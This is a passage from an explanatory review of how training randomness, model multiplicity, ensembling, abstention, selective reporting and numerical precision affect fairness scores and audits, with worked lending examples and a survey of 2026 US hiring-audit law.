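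Their averages support a stronger conclusion than "no significant difference". Before the experiments, they decided that a reduction of at least 0.05 in the gap would matter in practice. The average gap over the seven articles rose from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and fell from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity. Based on the reported standard deviations, the 95% intervals for the change are roughly −0.006 to 0.019 for gender and −0.015 to 0.011 for ethnicity. Both exclude a reduction of 0.05, at least on this test set.

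Setting such a threshold in advance partly answers the objection in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) that precise intervals are not a decision rule. An auditor still has to choose whether to correct the model, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing.

### The cost of more runs

Training a large model repeatedly may be impossible. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, estimates that reliable confidence intervals for its experiments would take at least 20 to 50 times more computation. With 100 seeds for each algorithm and task, the average interval was still 0.15 to 0.18 wide, on a scale that runs mostly from 0 to 1.

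But the first few extra runs help the most. If the scores are normally distributed, two runs give a valid t-interval, but with a standard deviation of 0.020 it would be ±0.18. A third run would narrow it to ±0.050, and five runs would narrow it to ±0.025. A few runs are therefore enough to detect large differences between methods. A developer who had planned one run at each of 20 settings could instead try four settings with five runs each.

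Developers can also repeat only the stages of training that take less compute. Ginjala and colleagues did this with one graphics processor per run, but their interval covers only the variation from the stage they repeated. Scoring many late epochs of one run takes even less compute, where it works as a substitute for repeated training.

Reusing σ from a smaller experiment is riskier. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training audio from 460 to 960 hours, the number of runs needed to detect a difference of 0.5 in the ethnicity ratio fell from five to one. They advise estimating the variation separately for each training setup.

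A laboratory that can train only one model can still report that model's bias score, with a bootstrap interval for the test data, and leave open whether its training method is fairer than another. This narrower claim is the relevant one for people who will deal only with that model. A company deciding which method to use for its next model would still need repeated training runs.

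## Averaging bias scores and averaging models

Researchers who have trained many models can average the models' bias scores, or they can combine the models into one system and score that. The two results can be very different. The average also depends on whether the researchers keep the sign of each gap or use its absolute value.

Suppose the bank's test set contains 100 men and 100 women who repaid their loans. The bank trains two models and approves an applicant only if both vote yes.

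| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap (men − women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 | 74 | +0.06 |
| Model 2 | 74 | 80 | −0.06 |
| Both models | 74 | 64 | +0.10 |

The mean of the two models' signed gaps is zero because one model favours men by 6 points and the other favours women by the same amount. The mean of their absolute gaps is 0.06. The combined model has a gap of 0.10, which is larger than either average. If the bank instead approved anyone with at least one vote, it would approve 80 men and 90 women, and the gap would be −0.10.

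The averages depend only on how many men and women each model approves. The combined gap also depends on whether the models approve the same people, and here they disagree about six men and 26 women.

An odd number of models prevents ties, but the combined gap can still differ from the average. Write s_i for the share of models that approve person i. Then

mean signed gap = average s_i for men − average s_i for women,

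gap of the majority vote = share of men with s_i > ½ − share of women with s_i > ½.

If 60% of the models approve each man and 54% approve each woman, the models' mean approval gap is 6 points, but their majority vote approves everyone and has no gap. If the figures are 51% and 49%, the mean gap is only 2 points, but the majority vote approves every man and no women.

The mean signed gap measures whether a training method tends to favour one group. The mean absolute gap measures how unequal a typical single model is, although noise in the test data inflates it. A combined model is a new model, so it must be tested separately.

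### Self-consistency and abstention

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, averaged scores and combined models on many standard fairness datasets. For each of ten splits into training and test data, they trained 101 models, each on a different bootstrap sample of the training data, and tested them all on the same people. They kept other sources of randomness fixed as far as they could, so the models differ mainly because of their training data rather than their random seeds.

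Their measure of agreement, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models, drawn at random, make the same prediction about a person. If B₀ of the B models predict a negative outcome and B₁ predict a positive one, it is

SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Self-consistency is 1 when the models are unanimous and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With 101 models, a vote of 90 to 11 gives 0.80. The formula does not use the true outcome, so models can be perfectly self-consistent and all wrong.

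With random forests (collections of decision trees) trained on the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants had self-consistency below 0.7. Almost a quarter were close to 0.5, so their predictions were close to coin tosses. On an older version of the Adult census data, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

Cooper and colleagues then combined the models by majority vote, with the option to abstain. Their system makes a prediction only if self-consistency reaches a chosen threshold, which was 0.75 in the main experiments. With 101 models, that means at least 87 must agree. They tested simple ensembling, where each vote comes from a single model, and super ensembling, where each vote is itself the majority vote of many models. Super ensembling makes the votes more consistent and reduces abstentions, but it lets through more mistakes.

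| Data and group gap | Average over single models | Simple ensembling | Super ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, false negative rate by sex | 6.3 points | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, false negative rate by ethnicity | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, false positive rate by race | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Cooper and colleagues conclude from these and many similar results that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair once researchers account for variance, even without a method for reducing bias. Adult was one of two exceptions. The finding also held for the New York mortgage records, which have 244,107 entries, so small datasets alone don't explain it. They think that many earlier reports of larger gaps came from choosing among a handful of individual models.

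In the table's first column, the gaps on the mortgage and COMPAS data were already small, and simple ensembling made them larger. Most of the apparent fairness there comes from averaging each group's error rate over many models, which lets opposite gaps cancel. Cooper and colleagues warn that there may be no individual model with the average gap, and they found that individual models had very different error rates for the same group. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that a method shouldn't be judged by one model than that any one of those models would treat people equally.

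Ensembling can widen the gap between groups even when it lowers the error rate for both. On the mortgage data, among applicants who got a prediction, simple ensembling cut the false negative rate from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for everyone else.

### People without a prediction

Abstention removes the hardest cases from the score. On the Adult data, single models misclassified 17% of people. Simple ensembling had an error rate of only 8% among the people it classified, but the rate would have been close to 40% among those it declined to classify. These rates imply that roughly a quarter of people got no prediction. On COMPAS with random forests, almost half would have got none.

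Those people still need a decision, which may make outcomes unequal even if the published score shows the groups as equal. Suppose a lender's system abstains on 10 of 100 creditworthy men and 30 of 100 creditworthy women. It approves 81 of the other 90 men and 63 of the other 70 women, so the approval rate among the applicants it decides on is 90% for both groups. But if abstention means no loan, the lender has approved 81% of all the creditworthy men and 63% of all the creditworthy women, a gap of 18 percentage points.

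Cooper and colleagues found that simple ensembling abstained on more men than women in the Adult data, though they report that large differences in abstention were rare. They argue that referring more of one group's cases to another decision process is better than making arbitrary and less accurate predictions about that group. Their argument assumes that another process exists. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, point out that people who propose abstention rarely say what happens next, and that abstaining on a loan application in effect denies it.

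### Ensembles of neural networks

Combining models without abstention can also change the gap. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, trained 1,000 neural networks and combined them in groups of ten by averaging their predicted probabilities. They compared each ensemble's score with the mean score of its members.

In one task, the networks predicted from face photographs whether a person was 40 or older. Ensembling raised accuracy by 2.2 points, but it widened the demographic parity gap between men and women by 2.2 points and the true positive rate gap by 1.7. When the networks predicted gender instead, ensembling narrowed the true positive rate gap between younger and older people by 0.7 points.

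Schweighofer and colleagues attribute these changes to differences in how much the networks' predictions differ from one another within each group. Averaging helps most where the networks make different mistakes, because those mistakes partly cancel. A group gains more accuracy when the predictions for it differ more, and the group that gained more was often the one that already had the advantage. Adjusting the decision rule for each group after averaging reduced the gaps and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

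Ko and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such ensembles have only positive effects on fairness. In most of their experiments, however, the groups were classes the network had to recognise, such as those with the lowest accuracy, and they measured accuracy alone. Schweighofer and colleagues used age, gender and race and standard group metrics, so their evidence is more relevant to a lender or hospital.

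### Fairer to groups, less consistent for individuals

Models with the same group rates can still disagree about individuals, and even about everyone. Suppose 20 models are each wrong about a different 5% of men and a different 5% of women, with no overlap. Every model has a 5% error rate for both groups, but every person gets a wrong prediction from one model and a right one from the other 19.

In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) found that methods for reducing gaps between groups can increase this kind of disagreement. They used data from Brazil's college entrance exam to predict students' humanities results, and compared white and Asian students with everyone else. They trained ten models with different seeds and applied several fairness corrections to each. Among the most successful corrected models, average odds fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while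 accuracy fell from 67% to 66%.

Two of the corrections made the predicted scores more stable across seeds for about half of the students, but much less stable for the other half. In one experiment on student performance, the corrected models' predictions for 20% of students were comparable to a coin flip, although the uncorrected models had mostly agreed. This side effect is avoidable, since a third correction produced models that agreed on the predictions for 90% of students.

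An additional requirement can increase disagreement even though it rules models out. Long and colleagues explain this with a model that accepts everyone above a cut-off on a single score. The most accurate cut-off has average odds of 0.15. A limit of 0.10 excludes it and leaves two other cut-offs tied for best, with the same accuracy and fairness. People who score between these two are accepted under one and rejected under the other, and the requirement doesn't favour either cut-off.

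Their remedy is to average the scores of m corrected models. If two laboratories each build such an ensemble from their own m models, the probability that the ensembles' scores for a given person differ by ν or more is at most

4 × exp(−ν²m/2).

The bound shrinks exponentially as m grows, but it is loose. For a difference of 0.1 and 30 models it is 3.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1, and it falls to 5% only at about 880 models. In the experiments, however, ensembles of 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on a dataset of American high school students were enough to make the scores as stable as those of single uncorrected models.

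Average odds for the ensembles were 0.04 on one dataset and 0.06 on the other, so the ensembles kept most of the improvement in fairness. Long and colleagues had no proof that ensembles must do so. *OxEnsemble* (2025) gives a condition under which an ensemble of approximately fair models is also approximately fair, for metrics based on error rates. Roughly, within each group, the majority must be right at least as often as it is wrong when the vote is close. A developer would still have to check this condition for small groups, which have little data.

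### Noise, arbitrary treatment or room to choose

Researchers disagree about what the variation between models means, partly because they ask different questions. Someone comparing training methods is right to treat it as noise and average scores over many models, but for an applicant near the cut-off, it means that the decision depends on chance differences in training.

Rudin and colleagues see the same variation as an opportunity, because a user can pick an equally accurate model that is also fairer or easier to understand. Cooper and colleagues object that this only moves the arbitrariness into the choice of model. The objection is weaker when the bank can give a good reason for its choice, such as a smaller gap. But the work of Long and colleagues suggests that several models may meet that criterion equally well and still disagree about the applicant.

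The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman are concerned with a different harm. An applicant rejected because of one employer's odd criteria can try another employer, but if every employer uses the same model, the applicant may be shut out everywhere. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), they suggest that decision-makers choose at random among equally good models. An ensemble would not prevent this exclusion, and its consistency would make the exclusion worse if every employer bought the same ensemble.

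The number of people affected varies a great deal. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied data from Catalan prisons, which have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They built 78 scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. Two systems chosen at random agreed on 91% of the people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%, even though they weighted the same facts very differently.

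Singh and Castillo also calculated the lowest agreement possible. For a large set of models with an average error rate of L, the expected self-consistency is at least about 1 − 2L(1 − L), which is 58% for an error rate of 30%. Agreement falls to this minimum when the models spread their errors as evenly as possible over people, but the Catalan models mostly made the same mistakes. All of these models had to have small group gaps and to lower a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation. Singh and Castillo think these requirements may have reduced disagreement, which would be the opposite of what Long and colleagues found, but they did not test the idea.

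For the remaining cases, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the models, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The table compares this rule with single scoring systems they fitted without trying to reduce group gaps.

| | Single models, average | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 17.0% | 31.1% |
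| Largest false positive rate gap between groups | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Largest false negative rate gap between groups | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

The rule gives far fewer people a wrong high-risk label but misses nearly twice as many of those who reoffend. It did better than majority voting or random choice on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for people who reoffend and the accuracy for those who do not. Part of that success may be specific to these data, because the training set included recent releases only if the person had already reoffended, which probably made the single models overestimate risk. The rule also becomes more lenient as models are added, because each new model can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it.

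Disagreement between models may also have little effect if people make the final decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models scored every applicant from 1 to 10 and gave different scores to more than 70% of them. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score, even if the two scores were far apart.

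So the arbitrary part of the score hardly affected the decisions. But the university never used the score as a cut-off, and officers also read essays and recommendation letters. If a bank automatically rejects everyone below a threshold, the arbitrary part can directly change who is rejected. The result also suggests that the scores had little influence on admissions, in which case a fairer model would not have changed much either.

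### How lay people want disagreements resolved

Meyer and colleagues asked 358 American adults what should happen when two equally good models disagree. Each participant considered one of eight uses for a model, such as detecting tumours, choosing people for tax audits or upgrading airline passengers. They rated a model's fairness, learned that a second model performed equally well but made different decisions, and rated fairness again.

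Overall ratings did not change significantly (p = 0.70). On a seven-point scale, participants became slightly less confident that the model's decisions would be good or fair (down 0.12) but slightly more willing to consider its use appropriate (up 0.13).

Participants had much stronger views about how to resolve the disagreement. Each made eight choices between pairs of remedies. They chose a human expert 79.5% of the time when that was offered, and random choice only 27.9%. They disliked keeping the original model, which is what most developers do, though they usually preferred it to random choice. They chose training a more complex model, the option closest to an ensemble, more than half the time. Their preference for a human expert was stronger when the stakes were high.

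These answers conflict with the philosophical case for random choice, but they don't refute it. The situations were hypothetical, and participants did not know whether the models disagreed about them. The descriptions also said that each model usually agreed with human experts, which made human judgment the standard of correctness and may have favoured the human option. As Lee and colleagues note, people who decide under time pressure are often inconsistent too.

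Human review is also expensive if models disagree about a large share of cases. Meyer and colleagues suggest using an ensemble to reduce the number of disputed cases and sending only those that remain to a person. The super ensembling of Cooper and colleagues could serve as that ensemble. The system's fairness would then also depend on the reviewers' decisions, so an audit would have to include the cases on which the ensemble abstained.

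## Choosing and auditing one model among many

Developers who have trained 20 equally accurate models usually put only one into use, and the obvious choice is the one with the lowest bias score. That score is likely to understate the model's bias, because they picked the model for its low score. How much fairer it will be in use than the other models depends on how much of the difference in their scores is real rather than due to chance.

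### The best of twenty

Suppose again that the bias score has a mean of 0.050 and a standard deviation of 0.020 over training runs. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the lowest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean:

0.050 − 1.87 × 0.020 ≈ 0.013.

If all the variation is noise in the test data, the 20 models have the same true gap of about 0.050, almost four times the figure reported for the chosen model. Choosing that model then does not reduce the gap for future applicants. If all the variation comes from real differences between the models, the chosen model's true gap is about 0.013, and future applicants get the full reduction. If the variation is partly noise and partly real, the share of the reduction that lasts equals the share of the variance that is real.

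| Models trained | Lowest score, on average | True gap if none of the variance is real | True gap if half is real | True gap if all is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.005 |

The lowest score alone can't show which of the last three columns applies, and earlier experiments give mixed evidence. In Jordan's experiment, the image classifier that did best on one half of the test images was only average on the other half, but most of the differences between Ginjala and colleagues' speech recognisers were real.

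The developer therefore needs a fresh test set of people whose results played no part in the choice. The chosen model's score on those people may still be too high or too low by chance, but it no longer tends to be too low. If the developer dislikes the new score and switches to the second-best model, the new data have become part of the selection and the problem returns.

Holding data back makes the choice of model less reliable. Suppose half the variance is real and the developer splits the existing test set in two, using one half to choose among 20 models and the other to report the result. Because the choice is based on fewer people, the chosen model's true gap rises from about 0.031 to 0.035. However, the reported score is easier to trust because it comes from data that played no part in the choice.

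### An opportunity and a legal duty

In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) see the variety of good models as an opportunity, as Rudin and colleagues do. If a fairer model is equally accurate, a company can't defend a large gap by saying that accuracy required it. They also expect the choice among models to remain as models improve, because more complex models, though often more accurate, are more sensitive to small changes in training and so may disagree more.

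In the United States, employers and lenders may have a legal duty to take this opportunity. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. The plaintiff must first show that the practice caused a disparity. The employer or lender can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

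The official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as it stood in 2022, applied this reasoning to lending. If a lender's business need is to predict defaults, an equally accurate model with a smaller gap looks like such an alternative. Black, Raghavan and Barocas conclude that lenders take a legal risk if they don't adopt the least discriminatory of the equally accurate models.

A model chosen for its fairness may reject applicants whom another model would have accepted. Black, Raghavan and Barocas cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that this does not wrong those applicants. Nobody is entitled to have one model chosen over an equally accurate alternative, so in her view they have not lost anything they were entitled to. But rejected applicants can still ask why they should be subject to this model when an equally accurate one would have accepted them. Black, Raghavan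 and Barocas therefore want developers to specify, justify and record the properties they want in a model besides accuracy.

### D-hacking

A search for the fairest model can also select one whose fairness scores on particular samples don't carry over to other people. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this d-hacking, short for discrimination hacking. The term is modeled on p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant, and both can happen by accident.

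To demonstrate it, they trained four kinds of model on Boston mortgage applications, using a correction meant to equalise positive prediction rates for men and women. They repeated this for ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. The table gives the demographic parity gap in percentage points.

| Model | Average over ten splits | On the split where logistic regression did best |
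|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

A lender who reported only the split in the last column could present the least fair method as the fairest. On the German Credit data, for example, logistic regression had an average gap of 9.2 points but a gap of only 0.8 on its best split. All four methods had average gaps between 8.1 and 9.2 points on this dataset, though, so none was much less fair than the others.

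Even a fresh test set may not help if it comes from the wrong population. When Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested models on applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, logistic regression had a gap of 8.7 points. In a more rural area nearby, the same model had a gap of 30.6 points. In a similar experiment predicting income, the support vector machine had the smallest gap in California, but logistic regression had the smallest when they applied the models to Tennessee.

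The two papers are largely compatible. Emily Black is the first author of both, and *D-Hacking* accepts that developers should use their freedom of choice to make models fairer, but it calls for better proof that they have. American courts have long expected people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is substantial and unlikely to be due to chance. Black, Gillis and Hall argue that companies claiming their models are fair should face comparable scrutiny.

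They recommend confidence intervals for fairness scores, a test plan registered in advance and a record of every analysis. The record matters because a score of 0.013 should be interpreted differently if it is the lowest of 20 than if it comes from the only model a company trained. They also suggest that regulators test models on a population that developers haven't seen. With enough attempts, developers can tune their models even to a hidden test set, so the regulator would have to replace the set regularly.

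### When places are scarce

The case for searching depends on whether the Rashomon set contains much fairer models. Jain, Wang and colleagues doubt that it does in *Allocation Multiplicity*, at least when there are more qualified people than places. Suppose six of ten candidates are qualified and there are five places. There are 60 ways to choose four qualified candidates and one unqualified candidate, all equally good by that count. But decision-makers normally give the places to the highest-scoring people, and good models tend to rank the same people at the top.

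Jain and colleagues tested this with partly synthetic data based on a hospital programme for high-risk patients. They counted as qualified any patient who would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses the following year. They simulated the selection many times, with 1,000 candidates each time, and looked for good models in four ways, including retraining on bootstrap samples and reshuffling the data.

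The fairness measure divides the average number of chronic illnesses among the selected Black patients by the average among the selected white patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. The lowest ratio from any of the good models was about 1.2, but a selection with just as many qualified patients could have had a ratio of about 0.9. Depending on the search method, 10% to 30% of qualified patients did not get a place under any of the models.

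Jain and colleagues built the selection with a ratio of 0.9 using the patients' later illnesses, which a hospital could not have known. That makes 0.9 the best possible result with hindsight, and a slightly unfair standard for judging the models. The comparison still shows that searching among models trained on the same information has limits, and that collecting better information might achieve more.

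A lottery for some of the places is a more practical option. Jain and colleagues simulated one that gives three-quarters of the places to the patients with the highest scores and fills the rest at random from the next-highest scorers, with two candidates for each remaining place. In the settings they report, the share of selected patients who were qualified fell by no more than about two percentage points. The lottery would give a chance to some people just below the usual cut-off, but not to those whom every model ranks near the bottom.

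### One task and 1.7 million scores

A developer can also get a better fairness score by changing the test instead of the model. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) studied this in *One Model Many Scores* using multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers try every plausible combination of choices and look at all the results.

Their task was to predict from US census data whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. They varied nine decisions about building the model, such as which variables to leave out, how to group ages and where to put the cut-off. These gave 61,440 combinations. They then scored each model in 28 ways by varying three decisions about the test:

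- whether to compare all racial groups separately or only white people with everyone else
- whether to leave out small groups that had been left out of training
- whether to test on everyone or on a subset, such as one city or only US citizens

This produced 1,720,320 scores. Each is the larger of the true positive rate gap and the false positive rate gap, so 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is the worst possible. When Simson and colleagues scored all the models the same way, the scores covered the entire range from 0 to 1 and correlated only weakly with predictive performance (0.149 for the F1 score).

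When only the test changed, 94.51% of the models had highest and lowest scores at least 0.9 apart, and 5.80% scored 0 on one test and 1 on another. One model with a typical spread scored 0.638 on the standard test and a perfect 0 on another.

Tiny groups probably explain much of this. The smallest racial category made up 0.01% of the data, and the two smallest together made up 0.33%. When a test compares every group separately, one or two people can produce a gap close to 1. The 61,440 models are also not a Rashomon set, because some of them predict very badly. Even so, a dishonest developer would need only one flattering test out of the 28.

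The choice of how to split the data into training and test sets alone accounted for 37.5% of the variation in scores, more than any other design decision, and its interaction with the cut-off accounted for another 31.3%. Each split puts different people in the test set, so this variation may come less from the models than from which members of the small groups were tested.

Simson and colleagues suggest using the whole distribution of scores to judge whether a reported score is robust. This need not mean training a model for every combination of decisions. A random 1% of the combinations, or about 600 models, gave almost the same estimates of which decisions mattered most as the full set did.

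### Pass marks and single ratios

Many audits use a score to decide whether a model passes. The best-known pass mark in American employment law is the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Black, Gillis and Hall note that courts and commentators regard it as a rule of thumb, and that under the official guidelines a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically significant.

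The lending example shows how sensitive the ratio is to retraining. In run 1, the bank approved 40% of women and 64% of men, a ratio of 0.63. In run 2, with the same accuracy, it approved 44% and 56%, and the ratio rose to 0.79. Both runs fail, but a bootstrap interval for run 2 would be about 0.69 to 0.89, so run 2 could easily have passed on a different sample of 1,000 borrowers.

A single ratio can also hide differences by combining too many decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all scored by algorithms from one vendor. Earlier research had pooled a vendor's data and found little adverse impact. In its separate analysis of each position, the paper found that 25.87% of the applications from Black candidates and 14.74% of those from Asian candidates were for positions with adverse impact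 against the candidate's group. But each position has fewer applicants than the whole dataset, so chance affects its ratio more.

### The same model, computed differently

The same finished model can get different audit results depending on how the computer does the calculations. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) varied only those calculations and kept the model, the test data and the cut-off fixed. Storing numbers with fewer bits makes a model cheaper to run but adds rounding, which can move a person's score across the cut-off if it was already close.

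The four tasks were predicting income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission. Changing only the arithmetic, with the stored weights untouched, changed a few individual decisions but no verdict under the main tests. One gap did cross the limit of 0.05 when the data were reweighted to represent the population, moving from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one graphics processor and 0.0503 on another.

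Cheaper settings like those companies commonly use had more effect. These settings can also round the weights or use different software, so arithmetic alone may not explain the effect. The clearest case was Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter language model that predicted from census records whether people were employed. Zhang and Chu compared the results for men and women, with a limit of 0.05 for each gap. The equalized odds gap here is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

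| Setting | Share predicted to be employed | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 44.7% | 0.0567 (fail) | 0.0515 (fail) |
| 8-bit | 54.4% | 0.0417 (pass) | 0.0394 (pass) |
| 8-bit, cut-off moved to select as many people as 32-bit | 44.7% | 0.0541 (fail) | 0.0481 (pass) |

The 8-bit version passed both tests that the 32-bit version had failed, but it also predicted employment for many more people. When the number of positive predictions was held equal, it failed on demographic parity again, and the remaining improvement in equalized odds was well within sampling error. Zhang and Chu therefore do not claim that 8-bit arithmetic makes the model fairer.

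At the cut-offs fixed in advance, every pass-fail verdict that changed had a 95% sampling interval containing the limit of 0.05. For the smaller models, 6 of the 17 verdicts with such an interval changed, compared with none of the other 43. For Mistral, 2 of the 5 verdicts with such an interval changed, compared with none of the other 15. No verdicts under the four-fifths rule changed.

This suggests that auditors could improve pass-fail audits by reporting the result as inconclusive when the interval contains the limit. This rule would have covered all eight changes, but it can miss others. At another cut-off that Zhang and Chu explored later, 8-bit arithmetic turned a fail into a pass even though the original interval, 0.065 to 0.081, was entirely above the limit.

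Retraining still matters more than a change in arithmetic. When Zhang and Chu retrained a small neural network with a new seed, 6 of its 60 verdicts changed. But a company usually knows when it has retrained a model, whereas moving the model to new hardware or software after an audit can change its decisions without anyone noticing.

A company could also try several settings for how the computer evaluates the model and submit the one that passes. Zhang and Chu call this contract shopping, where a "contract" is a full specification of those settings. They propose that the auditor list the acceptable settings before seeing any scores, run the model under each and report the full range of scores. This would add to the computing time an audit needs. On one processor, 32-bit arithmetic took 7.55 times as much computing time per decision as a common 16-bit setting.

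### American rules in 2026

New York City's Local Law 144, the best-known law on auditing hiring algorithms, requires employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have those tools audited for bias. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. The published audit summaries give selection rates and impact ratios, the ratios used in the four-fifths rule. As Zhang and Chu point out, the summaries don't record the numerical settings, so a reader can't tell whether the employer runs the model as the auditor tested it.

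Enforcement has been a more basic problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective". The faults included poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance checks. The responsible city agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

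Federal policy has moved away from disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, were unconstitutional. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* reports that the department accused the commission of pressuring employers to consider race in hiring and promotion.

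Knappenberger (2026) writes in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the DOJ opinion would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs could still point to a less discriminatory alternative, but it would have to serve that purpose equally well.

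The opinion does not repeal the Civil Rights Act or bind the courts. Zhang and Chu found that the four-fifths rule was still in the federal regulations on 8 October 2026, but it may not stay there. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the ones containing the rule, has gone to the White House for review.

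States can set their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

Where the law does consider alternatives, the Rashomon effect helps people who sue, because it makes an equally accurate and fairer model more likely to exist. But the selection effect applies to them too, so an expert witness who trains hundreds of models and presents the one with the smallest gap will probably overstate how much fairer it is. A court should ask both sides for results on fresh data.

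### Fairness cards for generative models

Testers have even more choices with generative models, which write text or create images instead of giving a yes or no. *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) proposes a standard format for reporting these choices, called Fairness Cards.

To show the need for them, they tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on descriptions of Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They used four kinds of prompt, with several wordings, seeds and settings for each, and measured how often the answers contained stereotyped words. They treated a rate above 5% as a problem. The rate was above 5% for all four groups when the model continued a story, but below 5% for all four when it wrote a human resources memo. An auditor who used only one kind of prompt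 could therefore have reported a problem for every group or for none, depending on the prompt.

The example concerns the overall rate of stereotyped language, not a gap between groups. If a model uses stereotyped words in stories but not in memos, the difference may be real, and both verdicts would then be correct. Averaging over all the prompts would hide that difference, so it is better to report the results for stories and memos separately.

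A Fairness Card lists the prompts and their variations, the groups compared, the seeds and number of samples, the uncertainty intervals and the scoring method. It also states how the testers counted refusals. If a model refuses more requests about one group and the testers discard those cases, the remaining answers may look fair even though people asking about that group get less help. The card should also identify any filters or hidden instructions in the product, because the public uses the whole system, not the model alone.

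Such a card would let readers see why two audits disagree, but a company could still try many prompts and report only those with the most flattering results. To prevent that, someone outside the company would have to choose the prompts before seeing any results, as Zhang and Chu propose for numerical settings.
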